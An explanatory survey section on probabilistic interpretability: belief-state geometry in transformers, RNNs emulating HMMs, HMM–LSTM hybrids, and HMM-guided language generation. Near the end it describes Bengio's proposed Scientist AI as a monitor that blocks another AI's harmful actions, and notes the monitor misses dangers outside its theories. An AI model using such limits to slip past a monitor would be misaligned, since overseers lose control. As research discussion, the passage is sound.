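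Researchers can also measure how well an explanation matches a black box. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turn an explanation into a predictor by adding up the effect it gives for each input, then check how well that predictor reproduces the black box's predictions on new data. On real data with dependent inputs, SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs, gave the best match. When the inputs were independent, SHAP did slightly worse than a method that plots the average prediction for each value of an input. Selbæk and Hammer also found that some widely used quality measures gave a damaged explanation a better score than an intact one. Their score can help a user choose between explanations, but it doesn't show where an explanation is wrong, so it only partly answers Rudin's objection.

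Rudin's own argument relies on there being many good models, which creates a more serious difficulty. If many models fit the data about equally well, a readable one gives only one of many possible accounts of the data. Breiman, the statistician she is answering, had used this point against people who inferred how nature works from a fitted model. Rudin agrees that such inferences are unsafe and recommends learning how data arise through methods that don't depend on any single model. Her argument therefore supports using an HMM to make forecasts that a doctor can check and correct, but gives much less support to using its emission table to learn how accurate a memory test is.

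## Is it better to build probabilities in or to find them in an opaque network?

Building a network from probabilities lets people read its weights, but usually makes it somewhat less accurate. A designer can instead keep an opaque network and get the probabilities another way. Researchers have done this by reading belief states from a network's activations, joining a hidden Markov model (HMM) to a network, and training an HMM to imitate a network.

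### Belief states inside a transformer

To predict an HMM's output as well as possible, a network has to keep track of the belief state in some form. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a transformer keeps it in a form that people can read. They used an HMM with three latent states and three symbols:

1. Train a transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences from the HMM.
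2. Run it on every possible input and record its 64 activations at each position.
3. Use the HMM's own tables to compute the exact belief state for each input.
4. Find the table W and the constants c that make W × activations + c as close as possible to the belief states.

A belief about three states is a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The exact beliefs for this HMM form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, and the mapped activations reproduced it closely. The pattern remained when Shai and colleagues fitted the map to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent every input to the middle of the triangle, so the map's flexibility didn't produce the fit.

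For an HMM like this one, however, the belief state can be calculated from the forecast of the next symbol, which the transformer had learned to make. In the patient model, for example, a 0.605 chance of a normal test next month implies a 0.44 chance that the patient is stable now. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process in which different beliefs can give the same forecast. It produces two random bits, then a bit that shows whether they differed, and starts again. 0 and 1 are equally likely before the first random bit and before the second, but the bits that come after differ in how predictable they are. The transformer represented such beliefs differently, and the distances between them in its activations matched the distances between the true beliefs (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol forecasts (0.31).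 The researchers found these beliefs only when they combined the activations of all the layers.

The forward recursion updates a belief one step at a time, while a transformer processes all positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer computes beliefs despite this difference. Its attention step starts from the long-run proportions of the states, computes how much each symbol would change the present belief if it were the only evidence, and adds up the changes. A symbol's influence shrinks by a constant factor with each step into the past.

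This shortcut can give impossible probabilities in the patient model. In the long run, a third of patients are declining. An abnormal test this month, taken alone, raises the chance of decline by 0.44, and one last month raises it by 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.31. After two abnormal tests, adding both increases to the long-run third gives 1.09, while the exact belief is 0.93. In the trained transformer, the activations after attention had the pattern the shortcut predicts, and the next part of the network turned it into a close match for the exact beliefs.

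Belief states grow with the number of latent states, but they may be easier to find in a realistic network if the network stores them in separate parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional latent state, into one stream of symbols. A belief about all the combinations takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, but separate beliefs about the five processes take only 5 × 2 = 10. The transformer's activations settled into about ten dimensions, with a separate subspace for each process, even in networks with room for all 242. Early in training, the networks tended to represent the processes separately even when they depended on each other and this made predictions worse. A reader may therefore be able to study one process at a time, but a network that simplifies in this way leaves out how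 the processes are related.

### Recurrent networks that imitate HMMs

A network can also produce an HMM's sequences without containing anything that looks like the HMM's states. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary recurrent networks to generate sequences with the same statistics as a given HMM. The networks received only random noise at each step, which they had to turn into random switches between outputs. They received no observations, so they had no belief state to maintain.

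The six HMMs each had three possible outputs. Four were chains of two to five states, in which the system can move only to a neighbouring state. One had three states that could each follow any other, and one had four states in a ring. Torre and colleagues checked how often each output occurred, how often it followed each of the others, how often the output changed, and how far the network's sequences were from the most similar sequences of the HMM. In the networks they studied most closely, which had 150 units, this distance was about the same as that between two sets of sequences from the HMM itself. They kept only the training runs that converged, and training converged less reliably for HMMs with more states.

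The two-state HMM switches with probability 0.05 at each step. Without noise, the activity of the network that imitates it always settled at a single point, though one might expect two. Noise pushed the activity into a loop with two slow regions, one for each common output. While the activity stayed in one region, two large groups of units accumulated the noise until it pushed three "kick neurons" above the threshold of their ReLU. These neurons quickly drove the activity into the other region, and three more kick neurons drove it back. When Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons, the network stopped switching.

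A reader can change the HMM's switching probability by editing one row of a table, whereas the network's depends on the amount of noise and on connections among dozens of units. The number of states isn't visible in the network either. Networks that imitated longer chains changed how their outputs depended on the position in the loop rather than developing more slow regions, so counting slow regions would give the wrong number of states for the five-state HMM.

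The match may also be less complete than it looks. Torre and colleagues describe the switching as nearly periodic, but an HMM's chance of switching doesn't depend on how long it has been in a state. Three of their four measures cover only single outputs and neighbouring pairs, so they could miss this difference.

### Latent states that nobody knows

In all these experiments, the researchers had written the HMM themselves, so they knew how many states to look for and could compute the true belief state for every input. Nobody has such a model of English, so there are no known belief states to fit the map to or check it against.

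*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) added a known latent variable to otherwise ordinary text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, which served as the latent states. At each token, the state had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. A smaller transformer then learned to predict this text without any information about the directions.

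A linear map from the new transformer's activations to the exact belief state had an R² of 0.49. The state it rated most probable was the true one 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the ring and the writing model. But the same kind of map reached 0.41 and 52% for a transformer that had no ring to learn, because in its training text the variable jumped to any other state with equal probability. Most of the success therefore came from recognising the style of each state, so reading out a belief is weak evidence that a network has learned a particular transition table.

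The average activations for the eight states gave better evidence. They were measured before the first switch in each document, so earlier states couldn't influence them. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states on a ring, the true order fitted these averages best. In the second transformer, it did not.

In a language model trained on real text, a single linear map may not be enough. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2, a small language model, lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model's forecasts came to match the distribution, and its activations for different averages lay along a curve. A linear test that separated two neighbouring averages worked less well the further along the curve it was applied. When the researchers moved the activations in a straight line from those for an average of 300 towards those for 700, the forecast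 at the halfway point had the right average but too wide a spread.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for beliefs in Gemma-2-9B without knowing the latent states. The search used a tool that splits a network's activations into thousands of simpler features, and found 13 candidate groups of features whose combined activity fills a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as beliefs would. If a group represents a mixture of states, the position in the triangle should predict the next token better than any single feature. Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one of two sets of examples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

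In one of the five, the corners seemed to represent text in the first, second and third person. Pushing the activations towards a corner produced the expected kind of text 42% of the time, but the best random group scored 36%. Levinson calls the results preliminary because no dataset gives the true state of ordinary text. Other features that vary together could produce the same shape.

### Joining an HMM to an LSTM

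Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, combined LSTMs and HMMs in three ways to predict text one character at a time. They first fitted a 20-state HMM to the activations of a trained LSTM, treating the activations at each step as the observation. This HMM gives a simplified description of how the LSTM's internal state changes. On Shakespeare's plays it had a loss of 2.74 per character, worse than both the 2.50 of a 20-state HMM trained directly on the text and the loss of the smallest LSTM they tested, so the description leaves out much of what makes an LSTM accurate.

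In the second design, they first trained an HMM on the text, then fed its belief state into the output layer of a small LSTM. The LSTM then had to learn only what the HMM missed. In the third, they trained both parts together by gradient descent. The table gives the loss on new text from Shakespeare and the source code of the Linux operating system. All the combined models in the table use a ten-state HMM.

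| | Shakespeare | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| HMM alone, 10 states | 2.69 | 2.76 |
| LSTM alone, 5 units | 2.41 | 2.54 |
| HMM first, then LSTM with 5 units | 2.30 | 2.33 |
| Trained together, 5 units | 2.21 | 2.37 |
| LSTM alone, 20 units | 2.03 | 1.88 |
| HMM first, then LSTM with 20 units | 2.05 | 1.87 |
| Trained together, 20 units | 1.97 | 1.91 |

The HMM clearly helped the LSTM with five units. With 20 units, adding an HMM trained beforehand changed the loss by no more than 0.02. Training the two together worked better on Shakespeare and worse on Linux, and took about ten times as long. Joint training can also change the HMM's tables to suit the combined prediction, so the tables on their own may no longer be the best description of the text.

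Krakovna and Doshi-Velez coloured the text by its most probable HMM state and found that some states picked out punctuation, indentation or comments in the code. The colours describe only the HMM, but the LSTM may be doing most of the predicting. The output layer adds the contributions of the two parts before the softmax. After a normal and then an abnormal test, the patient HMM gives a 0.40 chance that the next test is abnormal. If an LSTM adds 2 to the log-odds, the combined prediction is 0.83. A doctor who read only the HMM would expect a normal test, but the combined model predicts an abnormal one, and nobody can see why the LSTM raised the probability.

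Comparing the losses shows how much such an explanation could cover. For the Linux code, the LSTM with 20 units predicts almost equally well with or without the HMM, so a description in terms of HMM states accounts for very little of the LSTM's advantage over the HMM. When Krakovna and Doshi-Velez predicted heartbeats from medical signals, however, the HMM alone did about as well as the best combined model. On one patient's data, the HMM had a loss of 0.34 and the best combined model 0.33. On data from several patients, the HMM, the LSTM and the combined model all reached 0.54. The HMM would explain nearly everything in these cases, but one could also leave out the LSTM.

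### An HMM that imitates a language model

A language model gives the probability of the next token, but users often care about the rest of the text, such as whether a sentence will contain the word "snow". With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to continue a text by ten tokens, so nobody can add up the probabilities of all the continuations that contain "snow". A hidden Markov model (HMM) can compute such a sum exactly, because the chance of seeing the word later depends only on the current latent state.

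Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, used this to make a language model follow rules. They generated millions of sentences with a version of GPT2-large and trained an HMM with 4,096 states to give them high probability. The language model and the HMM then choose each token together:

P(next token | text so far, rule) ∝ P_LM(next token | text so far) × P_HMM(rule will be met | text so far, next token)

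Suppose the language model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and "cold" 0.4, and the HMM puts the chance of "snow" appearing later at 0.1 after "the" and 0.3 after "cold". The products are 0.06 and 0.12, so "cold" now has a probability of two thirds.

If a token would make it impossible to meet the rule, the HMM gives it a probability of zero, so the system never chooses it. In a test that required sentences to use three to five given words, every sentence did so, compared with 89% to 98% for three rival methods. This guarantee holds even if the HMM imitates the language model poorly, but the quality of the writing depends on the imitation. When Zhang and colleagues used versions of the HMM from successive stages of training, the text improved as the imitation did.

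Later systems extended the method. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter language model combined with a 2-billion-parameter HMM beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at inserting text that had to satisfy logical rules. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) applies an HMM to qualities that have no logical definition, such as style or safety. In the hybrid of Yidou-Weng and colleagues, where a transformer supplies the belief state, this kind of control reduced the text's average toxicity score from 0.254 to 0.015 and slowed generation by 14%.

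The HMM's answers are exact only for the HMM. If it gives "snow" a 30% chance, the language model might give 20% or 40%. Generating 10,000 continuations with the language model and counting how often "snow" occurs would normally estimate a true 30% chance to within about one percentage point. But an event with a one-in-a-million chance would probably not occur in that sample, so the HMM's figures for rare events are hard to check. A 4,096-state HMM also carries forward at most 12 bits of information about the text so far, so it has to ignore most of what a language model can use.

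The HMM does not show how the language model reaches its predictions either. It learns from the language model's text, so its states need not correspond to anything in the activations. It can also go out of date as the language model changes. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) trains an HMM on a language model's output once, before reinforcement learning, and uses it throughout, so the HMM still describes the original version.

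### Guarantees and coverage

AI safety researchers want to know the probability of rare, harmful events, where imitation is hardest to check. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue for a system that computes such probabilities explicitly. Their proposed Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. One part would propose theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. The system could estimate the chance that another AI's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance is too high.

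Weighing several theories matters most when a less likely one predicts a disaster. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.7 and gives an action a 1% chance of causing harm, while another has a probability of 0.3 and gives it a 20% chance. The combined risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.067. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 0.01 and might allow the action.

Scientist AI would assign probabilities to theories and statements that people can read, but large neural networks would compute those probabilities. The networks' weights would not themselves be probabilities, and they would be as opaque as any others. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computation would bring the answers closer to those of exact Bayesian reasoning. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. The main objection is that no such system matches the leading language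 models. That matters even if the system only checks another AI's plans, because it can't recognise a danger that its theories don't include.

Building probabilities in guarantees only that the model computes with the numbers a reader sees. Some of those numbers can still be wrong, as in Baucum and colleagues' simulations. Reading beliefs out of an opaque network lacks even this guarantee, because a linear map can find information that the network doesn't use. It can also miss information that the network stores in another form. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts the random-bits process perfectly, although no linear map recovers its beliefs.

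The advantage of reading probabilities out of an opaque network is that it works, at least in part, on the networks people already use for language, where an HMM's predictions are far worse. For a disease with three stages and a yearly test, a designer can build the probabilities in and get the guarantee with little loss of accuracy. For a language model, the guarantee covers only a narrow rule, such as including a given word, or a separate HMM that imitates the model imperfectly.
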